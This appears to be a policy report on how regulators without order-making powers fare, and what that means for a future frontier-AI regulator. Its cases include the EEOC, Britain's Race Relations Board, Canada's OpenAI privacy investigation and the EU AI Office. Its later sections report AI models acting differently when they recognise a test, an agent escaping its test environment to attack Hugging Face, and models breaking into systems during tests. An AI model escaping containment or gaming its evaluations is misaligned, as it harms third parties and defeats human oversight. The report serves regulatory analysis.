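| Six years before the 1972 act | 47.8% | Before and after a formal finding |
| 1973–1975 | 49.2% | Before and after a formal finding |
| 1997 | 26% | After a formal finding only |
| 2008 | 31% | After a formal finding only |
| 2016–2019 | 41% | After a formal finding only |
| 2025 | 34.5% | After a formal finding only |

The first two rows include employers who settled before the agency had made a formal finding, so they are not comparable with the rest. When the Comptroller General looked at conciliation after a finding, the quarterly success rate ranged from 23 to 49 percent over three years in the 1970s. All the later figures fall within that range, so there is no clear sign that the agency's half-century with the right to sue has made employers more willing to settle at this stage.

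Lawsuits are still rare. In 2025 the EEOC received 88,201 new charges and filed 94 discrimination suits. A fairer measure is how often it sued after finding reasonable cause, which was less than 8 percent of the time in 2014, according to JD Supra's *Employment Law Update*. The EEOC obtained what it counts as a favorable result, including settlements, in 96.5 percent of the lawsuits that ended in 2025.

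The EEOC may not sue a company that holds out, so the chance of losing in the previous section's inequality has to be multiplied by the chance of being sued. With an 8 percent chance of a suit and a 96.5 percent chance of losing it, the expected cost of a $1 million penalty is only about $77,000. Legal limits on damages reduce the threat further. In one recent harassment case, a jury awarded a worker more than $2 million, and the court had to cut the award to the statutory maximum of $300,000.

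If the agency doesn't sue an employer, the worker still can. The agency noted in 2021 that many workers never do, often because they cannot find a lawyer. An AI regulator might not have even this help. If a developer skips a promised safety test and no one is harmed, there may be no one with a reason to sue.

Conciliation talks are short, with a median length of 53 days by Seyfarth's calculation. Checking that employers keep their agreements has proved harder. The auditors criticized the EEOC's monitoring in 1976, and in 2025 the agency was still developing technology to track compliance. It has rated its progress on monitoring as "partially met" in each of the last four years.

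### Britain's Race Relations Board

Britain's Race Relations Act 1965 banned racial discrimination in places of public resort, such as pubs and hotels. A three-member board supervised local conciliation committees (seven, according to South Asian Britain's *Race Relations Act 1965*). The board's first chair, Mark Bonham Carter, traveled to the United States to study how conciliation worked there.

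Lord Wade described the procedure to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1967). A conciliation officer interviewed the complainant and then tried to interview the accused. Two committee members decided whether there was a case to answer. If there was, the committee sought a settlement and an assurance about future conduct. If this failed, the committee reported to the Board. If the Board thought the discrimination was likely to continue, it referred the case to the Attorney General, who could then bring a civil case.

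Most complaints never got that far because the law did not cover them. The Runnymede Trust notes that only 85 of the 309 complaints the Board received by March 1967 fell within the act. The others concerned jobs, housing or financial services. Even within its subject, the act was inconsistent, since it barred pubs but not shops selling takeaway alcohol from refusing customers because of race.

By June 1967, the Board had referred three cases to the Attorney General. The first was open to some doubt. The second involved flagrant discrimination, but it was disputed whether the premises counted as a place of public resort. The third was still under consideration. Inside Housing's *60 years on* reports that the total had reached only four by 1968. Lord Wade took the small number of referrals as evidence that conciliation was working. But a publican following these cases would also have learned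 that refusing to cooperate carried little risk.

The Race Relations Act 1968 fixed the two most obvious problems by extending the ban to employment, housing and services and letting the Board bring cases itself in certain county courts. The Attorney General no longer decided which cases went to court, but The National Archives' *Race Relations Board* explains that only the Board could start proceedings. Many employment complaints first went to voluntary bodies run by employers and unions. The Board still could not compel witnesses or documents.

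In a 1975 White Paper, the government argued that the system relied too heavily on individual complaints. People who never learn why an employer rejected them are unlikely to complain, so the Board could miss widespread discrimination. The Race Relations Act 1976 therefore replaced the Board with the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission could start formal investigations, demand documents and testimony in some of them, and issue non-discrimination notices, which were binding instructions to stop an unlawful practice. Victims could now take their own cases to court.

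The stronger powers moved many of the legal disputes to an earlier stage. In 1982 the Court of Appeal let Amari Plastics challenge the factual findings behind a notice it had received. Two years later, in a case about the kitchenware maker Prestige, the House of Lords ruled that the commission could not investigate a named company unless it already suspected that company of breaking the law. The same condition would be a serious obstacle for an AI regulator, which may need a company's records before it has any specific suspicion.

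### A more favorable case: Denmark's consumer ombudsman

In the 1970s, the Nordic countries created consumer ombudsmen, public officials who police advertising and other business practices. They generally negotiate with a company first and go to court if that fails. Sweden's ombudsman began work in 1971, alongside a specialist Market Court.

The Danish version is especially relevant because its legislation made negotiated promises enforceable. Under the Marketing Practices Act of 2005, the ombudsman had to seek compliance through negotiation and could demand information. If a company broke a promise made in those negotiations, the ombudsman could order it to keep the promise. The ombudsman could also issue an order against a clear violation that negotiation had failed to end. In most other disputes, the ombudsman had to ask a court to ban the practice.

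The act also let the ombudsman impose a temporary ban if waiting for a judge would defeat the ban's purpose, but the ombudsman had to start a court case by the next working day to confirm it. A company could also ask in advance whether a planned campaign would be lawful. If the answer was yes, the ombudsman could later object to the campaign only if someone else complained.

Denmark is a mixed example because its ombudsman relied mainly on negotiation and the courts but also had limited power to issue orders. It had that power in the two situations where the EEOC and the Race Relations Board were weakest: after a broken promise and while waiting for a judge.

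The Danish ombudsman is a good source of ideas for legislation. It is weak evidence that the design works, because no settlement rate comparable with the EEOC's seems to be available for it. Some of its success may also come from dealing with advertisements, which are public and which a company can often change cheaply.

### Why settlement rates can mislead

A regulator that settles 90 percent of its cases may have frightened companies into cooperating. It may also have asked for very little, or pursued only companies that were already willing to comply.

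A settlement rate does not show how much the settlements achieved. Suppose two regulators each find 100 companies that skipped a required safety test. One asks them to run the test, and 40 agree. The other asks for a letter promising to be more careful, and 90 agree. The second regulator has more than twice the settlement rate but has obtained no tests. The Race Relations Board's assurances raise this problem, because a publican could promise not to discriminate again while giving up almost nothing, and a count of settlements would not show whether he kept the promise.

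The EEOC's success rate in conciliation may be low partly because the agency settles many of the easier cases earlier, through mediation. In 2025 it resolved 70 percent of its 11,346 mediations, about twice its success rate in conciliation. The agency runs both processes under the same laws, but employers volunteer for mediation, often before anyone has investigated, while conciliation begins after the agency has found against them. By then, many of the employers who were willing to settle have already done so. The Comptroller General similarly said in 1976 that if the agency settled more of its strongest cases before a formal finding, its success rate after such findings would tend to fall.

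The before-and-after comparison from 1972 also has this weakness. The cases changed along with the powers, since the new law covered smaller employers and state governments. The agency's demands probably changed too. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that a hiring test could be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, which gave the agency grounds to ask for more. If employers were conceding more in each settlement, a flat settlement rate could hide a real gain. The auditors did not assess the quality of the settlements, but they surveyed people who had taken part in successful ones, and about 62 percent of the workers were generally satisfied.

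An AI regulator could avoid some of this confusion by recording what it first asked for, what the company agreed to, and whether the company did it. It should also publish what happened after talks failed, which no one could tell from the EEOC's records in the 1970s. Because it would oversee only a few developers, it could describe each case individually and would hardly need a settlement rate.

### What separated success from failure, and how AI differs

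The clearest lesson from both agencies is that a right to go to court has little effect if the regulator seldom uses it. The Race Relations Board had to persuade another official to sue. The EEOC could sue on its own after 1972, but had too few cases that its lawyers were willing to take. Atlanta's lower rejection rate suggests that regulators should involve lawyers from the start of an investigation, so that every demand in conciliation rests on evidence that could persuade a judge.

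Coverage and speed mattered too. A better conciliation procedure could not have helped the 224 people whose early complaints to the Board fell outside the act. At the EEOC, many workers had moved on before the agency reached their cases, because the wait was two years. A regulator will also struggle to make agreements worthwhile if it has to begin a new case whenever a company breaks one. Denmark's rules on broken promises address this problem.

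These lessons come from fields that differ from frontier AI in important ways:

| Field | Number of companies | Can outsiders see a violation? | Can a later order repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US job discrimination | Most employers with at least 15 workers | Partly; workers see the decision but often not the reason | Often, through back pay or a job |
| British public places, 1965 | Thousands of pubs, hotels and similar premises | Usually; the refusal happens in front of the customer | Partly; the humiliation remains |
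| Danish marketing | Most businesses that sell to the public | Usually; advertisements are public, though the facts behind them may not be | Often, through withdrawal or refunds |
| Frontier AI | A handful | Often not; training records and internal uses are private | Sometimes; a company can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights |

Because there are few frontier AI companies, an AI regulator would not face 88,000 complaints a year, as the EEOC does. It could prepare every serious case for trial, so its threat to sue could be much more credible than the EEOC's. But losing one important case could weaken its position with all the other developers, and it would have fewer chances to learn from experience.

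Violations are harder to see in AI than in any of the older fields. The EEOC and the Board could wait for complaints because people usually knew that an employer or a pub had turned them away. The public cannot tell whether a developer trained a model for six weeks after its safety test. Complaints would have to come mostly from employees, outside testers and other companies, and the regulator would need to examine records without waiting for a complaint.

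Delay matters more when the harm can't be undone. An employer that loses a case after two years can pay two years of lost wages, which partly makes up for the lost job. If an untested model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers during those two years, an order to run the missing test comes too late for the patients. An order also comes too late if the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, because other people will already have copies. Court referral therefore suits a disputed audit or a missing report better than a release that can't be undone, unless the judge can act before the release.

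## What have regulators without power to give orders got from AI companies?

Canada has come closest to trying this design on a frontier developer. In April 2023 the office of its federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, began investigating OpenAI, and published its findings on May 6, 2026. The privacy commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta took part. Unlike Dufresne, they can issue orders, so the case also allows a comparison of what regulators with different powers did with the same evidence.

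Japan's government has even weaker powers over AI companies. It used them in January 2026, when X's chatbot was producing sexualized images of real people.

### What the federal commissioner can do

Dufresne enforces Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), usually called PIPEDA. He can summon witnesses, make them testify under oath and demand documents, to the same extent as a superior court. He can also enter a company's premises, copy its records and question people there in private. He can try to settle a complaint through mediation or conciliation.

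When an investigation ends, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada can only make recommendations. If the company refuses to follow them, the commissioner or the person who complained may in certain circumstances apply for a court hearing, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA*. Under the Government of Canada's text of the act, the court can order the company to correct its practices, make it publish a notice about the corrections, and award the complainant damages, including damages for humiliation, but the act's list of remedies does not include a fine.

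Since 2015 the commissioner has also been able to sign a *compliance agreement*, a formal version of the commitments described earlier. According to the Government of Canada's text, once he signs one he can no longer take the matters it covers to court and must ask the court to suspend any case he has already started. The person who complained can still sue. If the company breaks the agreement, the commissioner can return to the original dispute or ask the court to order the company to comply. Denmark's consumer ombudsman could issue such an order without going to court.

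He may also make public what he learns in a case if he thinks this is in the public interest. Because he can't threaten fines, his main sources of pressure are publicity and the prospect of a court order.

### Three years of investigation

The case began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. A month later the federal office closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the three provinces. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the full account. The report covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT when the investigation started.

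OpenAI's lawyers made long written submissions. Investigators interviewed employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters, at the federal office near Ottawa and by video. From November 2023 to May 2024 they tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory, using it as an ordinary customer would. They then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with proposed remedies and met the company several times to discuss it, which amounted to a conciliation stage.

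OpenAI disputed the regulators' authority as well as their conclusions. It argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before it released ChatGPT in Canada on November 30, 2022, because it had no office or staff there. That would have excluded much of the data collection. It also argued that the laws did not cover answers people generated for private use, and that British Columbia could not act where the federal law applied. The regulators rejected all three arguments. They noted that OpenAI had used Canadians' information to build a product it later sold to Canadians, and that exemptions for private use protect individuals, not companies. Scassa (2026) pointed out in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that Facebook and the facial recognition company Clearview AI had also challenged the commissioners' jurisdiction, and called it disappointing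 that companies do this so regularly.

The investigation took 37 months, and OpenAI had withdrawn both models by the time the regulators published their findings. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 in April 2025, about 25 months after its release. The regulators did not test any later models, but they did consider whether the safeguards OpenAI described for those models were adequate.

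### What the regulators found

The regulators accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate reason to collect data, and that a model needs varied text, including casual conversation, to learn how people use language. They objected mainly to how much OpenAI had taken. More than 99 percent of its initial training data came from publicly accessible sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). These included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, their politics and their children. OpenAI had removed some kinds of website, such as directories of personal details, but the regulators thought this was not enough.

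The most important dispute was over consent. Canadian federal law distinguishes express consent, where a person says yes, from implied consent, where a company may reasonably infer it. OpenAI said it had implied consent to train on public web pages. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners disagreed, because some of the information was sensitive and almost nobody who posted on a forum before 2022 would have expected a company to train a chatbot on their posts. Quebec's regulator applied different rules and found that OpenAI had not documented how it had informed people or obtained their consent.

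The regulators also found that:

- OpenAI had never measured how accurate ChatGPT was when it answered questions about people, and its warnings about errors were not prominent enough.
- It had not explained clearly that its training data could include posts from blogs, forums and social media.
- People could not reliably see, correct or delete the information it held about them. OpenAI often could not tell which "John Smith" in its data was the one making the request.
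- It had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data.

OpenAI had also trained its models on a small share of users' conversations, after separating them from accounts and filtering out some identifying details. The regulators decided this one point in OpenAI's favour because they considered the use proportionate, although three of them said that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

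An OpenAI cofounder told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's biggest concern before launch was ChatGPT's tendency to make things up. OpenAI released the product after limited tests suggested that it was somewhat safer and more factual than other models. In their finding on accountability, the regulators took this as evidence that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without dealing with risks it already knew about. OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but objected to the regulators relying on it.

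### What they asked for and what they got

OpenAI told the regulators that it already complied with the laws in most respects. It nevertheless listed changes it had made during the investigation and, after more talks, promised several others. The table compares the main recommendations in the joint report with the company's response.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums | No promise to stop; a new filter masks names, phone numbers and other details before training |
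| "Untrain" the models so that they no longer use data collected without consent, or show why this is impossible | Said that untraining is not currently feasible; retired both models |
| Show all users a permanent, conspicuous notice about sharing sensitive information | Promised a notice for people who use the website without signing in, before their first prompt |
| Measure ChatGPT's accuracy about people and make its limits much clearer to users | Added web search with links to sources and new factuality tests; promised a blog post linking to an article on accuracy |
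| Make the personal data that users can download easy to read | Promised within six months |
| Adopt a formal policy on keeping and deleting data | Adopted one; promised a report within six months on its controls over retired datasets |

OpenAI agreed most readily to explain itself better, and resisted the recommendations that would have restricted what data it could collect. The filter is a substantial change if it works as described, because it applies to the web data that makes up almost all of the initial training material. But a filter that masks a name and phone number may leave the rest of a post intact, and the regulators had asked OpenAI not to collect from such sources.

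Some of the promises are modest. OpenAI undertook to test, but not to introduce, a measure that would make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. It also made the easy promise to publish a blog post for Canadians, and had done so by the day of the findings, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). A spokesperson described the talks as a "collaborative process".

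The regulators acknowledged that the commitments differed "in many respects" from their recommendations, so they asked whether each commitment met the *intention* of the recommendation. This is a reasonable way to negotiate, since a company often knows a cheaper way to fix a problem than the official's first idea. It also gives the regulator a lot of room to call a compromise a success. Unlike with the EEOC's settlement statistics, outsiders can judge for themselves here, because the regulators published both the recommendations and the commitments.

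### One company, four conclusions

The four regulators agreed on most of the facts and reached different conclusions about where the case stood.

| Regulator | Can it issue orders? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | No | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Yes | Unresolved, because OpenAI lacks valid consent |
| Alberta | Yes | Unresolved, because OpenAI lacks valid consent |
| Quebec | Yes | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and data retention; no finding on openness or accuracy |

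"Conditionally resolved" means the company broke the law but has offered a remedy that the regulator accepts, provided the company delivers it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* attributes the different conclusions to differences in the four laws. In British Columbia and Alberta, the commissioners found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the data it scraped from the web and could not obtain it, whatever filters or notices it used. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, called it "very troubling" that OpenAI had apparently given so little thought to privacy law (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026).

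None of the three provinces announced an order against OpenAI, although their regulators, unlike the federal one, can issue orders. On the day of the report, they had obtained the same commitments as the federal regulator. British Columbia and Alberta found a continuing violation, joined the federal recommendations and agreed to help monitor OpenAI's commitments. Quebec made further recommendations, including that OpenAI stop training on users' chats unless users turn that setting on, and reserved the right to issue orders later.

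One possible reason is that an order to comply with the law would have been drastic. If OpenAI could not get consent for scraped data, complying might have meant withdrawing ChatGPT from the province or training a new model without that data. A regulator may hesitate to order that, particularly when a large neighbor has just declared the matter settled. The comparison also has too few cases and too many confounding factors to show that order-making power is useless. The provinces worked under different statutes, and OpenAI negotiated with all four regulators at once, so the possibility of a provincial order may have helped the federal commissioner get his settlement.

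### How the passage of time helped OpenAI

Dufresne gave three main reasons for accepting the commitments. The filter would greatly reduce the personal information in future training data, OpenAI had retired the models it trained without the filter, and people now know more about AI than they did in 2022. People who post on a public forum today are more likely to expect that a developer will train on their posts, and OpenAI's new notices would make this practice clearer still. Implied consent depends partly on what people reasonably expect, so a practice that was unlawful when OpenAI started could become lawful as the public got used to it.

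This is a serious weakness in a slow procedure. If a company introduces a new practice without permission, its own success may have made the practice normal three years later. The earlier inequality included the money a company earns while it waits for a ruling, but here waiting may also have improved its legal position.

Scassa thought that the commissioner had stretched the idea of consent because Parliament had given him no better legal basis. European law lets companies process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" and respect certain safeguards. Canada's federal law has no equivalent, so in Scassa's view Dufresne used implied consent instead, and the result was closer to "fantasy" than to a convenient fiction. Scassa still saw real value in a negotiated solution that improved privacy and probably avoided a lawsuit. Both sides had reason to avoid one because the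 Supreme Court of Canada had heard Facebook's appeal in a related privacy case in March and had not yet ruled.

### How much credit do the regulators deserve?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced in *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) that the investigation had led to better protection for Canadians, a claim that some of the changes support much better than others.

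The evidence that regulators influenced OpenAI is strongest for the promises it made at the end of the investigation. OpenAI probably would not have promised the Canadian blog post without a Canadian investigation. The notice for people who are not signed in closely follows a recommendation from Quebec's regulator, which had found that users of the free website did not know enough about how OpenAI used their chats. OpenAI also agreed to make its data downloads more readable after the regulators tried them and found them hard to understand.

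It is harder to tell whether Canada's investigation led to the filter. OpenAI introduced it during the investigation and presented it as an answer to the regulators' concerns. But other authorities were asking about the same practices. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a preliminary assessment of ChatGPT in May 2024 and an opinion on AI models that December. OpenAI may have built one tool to satisfy all of them. Canada could have led OpenAI to introduce the filter sooner or make it broader, but the published evidence does not show whether it did.

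The regulators deserve the least credit for OpenAI retiring its old models and adding web search. OpenAI probably would have done both without an investigation, because it had released better models and customers want a chatbot that can look things up. Yet the retirement was one of Dufresne's three reasons for treating the complaint as resolved. If a developer replaces its models every two years anyway, a regulator that counts each replacement as a remedy will appear more effective than it is.

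There is also some doubt about how well the new safeguards work. The federal office's backgrounder states as fact that OpenAI has put them in place. Alberta published nearly the same text but added in several places that OpenAI "has indicated" this. Alberta's wording is more careful, since the regulators had not tested the newer models themselves.

The regulators argued that because OpenAI had now found a less intrusive way to train its models, using the filter, it could have found one earlier. So by improving its practices, OpenAI helped to prove that its old ones had broken the law. If that finding had carried a large fine, the company's lawyers might have advised it to change nothing until the case was over. Under the federal law, the finding caused OpenAI some embarrassment, and the improvement led to a settlement. This is an advantage of having a regulator that cannot punish past conduct,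 at least when the most urgent task is to change what the company does next.

### What if OpenAI breaks its promises?

OpenAI agreed to send the regulators reports with evidence every three months until it has kept all its commitments. The deadlines fell on August 6 and November 6, 2026. The commitment does not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders may have trouble finding out whether the company met the deadlines.

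The federal office's overview, backgrounder and news release all refer to OpenAI's commitments, and none of them mentions a compliance agreement, whose terms the commissioner could ask a judge to enforce. Without such an agreement, he would probably have to go back to the original complaint and prove that OpenAI broke the privacy law, after having announced that the company's measures would resolve the problem. OpenAI could reply that he had read the law too strictly, as it argued throughout the investigation.

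A frontier AI regulator should use a formal agreement whenever the statute provides for one, even if an informal promise is quicker to get.

### Canada's plan to replace the model

In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), Dufresne said the case showed the need to modernize the law. Forty days later, on June 15, the government introduced Bill C-36. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), it was the third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy rules for business, after two bills died in Parliament.

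The bill would end the arrangement under which OpenAI settled. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would issue binding orders and levy fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue for the most serious offenses, according to CFJC Today, a Canadian news outlet. The privacy commissioner had been asking for such powers for years, but the bill would give them to the new commission. It would also provide for interim orders and keep compliance agreements, according to the headings listed by the Parliament of Canada. The bill was still awaiting a decision in September, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026).

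The Government of Canada (2026) justified the bill mainly by the age of the existing law, which is more than 25 years old and predates deepfakes and the large-scale use of AI, so the bill does not prove that the old model failed. But the government had seen a regulator with informal powers handle a frontier developer, and it chose to give that regulator's successor stronger powers.

A regulator's powers are also of little use outside its remit. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the shooter had got around the ban with a second account. The law contained no duty to warn authorities, so Dufresne had little basis for negotiating over one. When reporters raised the case at the May news conference, he called such a duty a separate issue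 that Parliament might take up.

### Japan, X and the Grok images

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, relies much more on cooperation. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, and officials said the government could publicly name the worst offenders. The act as passed had no penalties and gave the government no special route to court like the one in Canada's privacy law.

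An early test came in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Governments responded in very different ways within about two weeks.

| Date | What governments did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | India demanded a report from X within 72 hours | |
| January 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asked X to explain itself by January 9 | |
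| January 8 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| January 9 | | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
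| January 16 | Japan said that it had asked X for improvements and was looking into the matter | |
| January 23 – February 1 | Malaysia and then Indonesia restored access after X gave assurances | |

The order of events fits the idea that binding action works better than requests. After regulators' first questions, X put the feature behind a paywall, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. X went much further five days later. By then, Britain had opened a formal case, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Those two countries also used their blocks as bargaining tools, lifting them once X had promised safeguards.

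But the order of events does not show what caused X's decision on January 14. Public anger was growing throughout those two weeks, and X could not easily make a separate product for each government that complained. X may have been responding to the blocks, Ofcom, California, its own users or all of them. Japan's public announcement could not have caused the decision, because it came two days later. An earlier private request from Japan could have played a part, but it would have been one of many influences.

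Japan probably benefited from pressure that other countries applied. A government with weak powers can often benefit this way when a company changes its product worldwide, but it is less likely to when the company adapts to each country's law. X did some of both. Besides the general restriction on editing, it said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. That block would not help a country that had issued advice but had no law against the images.

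### When nobody can insist

The number of developers that let the US testing body CAISI see their models before release is a poor measure of what this voluntary testing achieves. A better measure would be how often developers delayed or changed a model because of what officials found, but a voluntary scheme does not oblige anyone to reveal such delays or changes.

An audit of earlier promises gives some idea of how much developers do when there is no regulator. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as outside testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed scheme based on those commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average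 was only a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores measure public evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. A developer with excellent security may not want to tell potential thieves how that security works, and its website would then look the same as the website of a developer that had done nothing since 2023. A regulator with the power to demand security records in confidence could tell the two apart.

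## How can a regulator investigate a developer that knows more than it does?

A regulator that can demand a developer's security records still has to know which records to ask for, understand them, and convince others that it has read them correctly. The developer has an advantage at each step. The European Union has written unusually detailed rules for reducing that advantage. Its AI Office can also issue orders and fines, but a regulator without those powers could copy most of its methods of investigation.

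### What each side knows, can test and can prove

The developer has the training data, earlier versions of the model, unpublished test results, and the messages in which its staff argued about the release, while outsiders have only the product and what the company chose to write about it.

The regulator's staff can test the model themselves, but testing has limits. If the model refuses 300 harmful requests chosen at random from the kinds that real users make, they can be 95 percent confident only that it would obey fewer than about 1 in 100 such requests, or 10,000 in a million. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, an effect that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among the findings of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI. The developer's staff have more time, more computing power and earlier versions to compare, but they face the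 same problems, and sometimes neither they nor the regulator's staff know how dangerous the model is.

A company may have good evidence that its model is safe but be unwilling to publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A regulator may also be right but unable to prove it in court, where a non-specialist judge will want dated documents, witnesses, and tests that someone else can repeat.

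The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a procedure for using secret evidence fairly. Before the Commission fines a company, it must show the company the documents behind its preliminary findings, with other people's secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share its contents with the company. The company can therefore challenge evidence from a rival or a customer without learning that firm's secrets.

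### The records an inquiry would need

No single kind of record would have settled the invented complaint, and a company could make any of them misleading without forging anything.

| Evidence | What it could show in the invented complaint | How a company could select it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Whether the released model was better at cyberattacks than the version the experts tested | Send only the favorable test runs |
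| Decisions under the safety framework | Who decided against a second test, and why | Send the final memo without the objections to it |
| Incident logs | Whether the model had already attacked something during testing or internal use | Define "incident" narrowly |
| Deployment records | When the code-running feature went live, and for whom | Count public releases and leave out internal use |
| Staff testimony | Whether managers knew that the framework called for a second test | Choose which employees the regulator meets |

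Choosing which test runs to report is an especially effective way for a company to mislead a regulator. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability only half the time, and the company runs it five times. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one run will miss the ability, and the company can send the regulator only that one. The regulator should therefore request dated records of every run, including those the company abandoned.

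Incident logs may contain far more than the public knows. In July 2026, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A company may have legitimate reasons for refusing to hand over such records. They could reveal trade secrets, help thieves steal the model, or become evidence in a customer's lawsuit. If nothing compels disclosure, the regulator gets only what the company chooses to share. The European Commission was in this position in May 2026, before its powers took effect. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. But after four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that had started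 the debate about AI and hacking, the Commission still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to answer the European Commission's requests for information under the AI Act. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the act requires a developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The article does not require the Commission to suspect a violation first, a condition that hampered Britain's Commission for Racial Equality. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

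The legal news site Mondaq reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) also reports 3 percent, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access.

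The European Commission's AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a *systemic risk*, the EU's term for a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Under the regulation of July 2026, the Commission can ask the company to give testers access to the API, the source code, the model's weights, and the computers that run it, up to every level of access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its model to pass them.

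The AI Office's investigative powers are weakest on staff testimony. Articles 91 and 92 cover information and access to models, but neither mentions interviews. The Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates an AI *system*, meaning a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. It supervises such products when the same company also built the model, so it could question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT. It is less clear whether it could also ask them how OpenAI trained the underlying model. Canada's privacy commissioner has much weaker sanctions than the AI Office but a stronger power to obtain testimony, because it can question witnesses under oath.

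### How the office hears about problems

An information request works best when someone has told the regulator what to look for. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, mostly academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can send the office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the office can then use its powers to demand information or test the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

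Businesses that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about the model's developer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them for reasons and, where possible, documents. They have to identify themselves to the Commission, which promises confidentiality. These businesses may notice that a model has changed before any official does, but they depend on the developer for their own products and may hesitate to start a dispute.

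The engineer in the invented complaint would do better to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which is open anonymously to people with a professional connection to a developer. It is one of several tools the office has launched to support enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An inside tip is valuable because it names a particular test or decision. The regulator can then use its ordinary powers to demand the records of it, and the case no longer depends on the informant's word.

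### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within four weeks of gaining them. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to August 29, 2026, but they must have gone out slightly earlier, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on August 26. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the requests followed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's admission that three of its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests.

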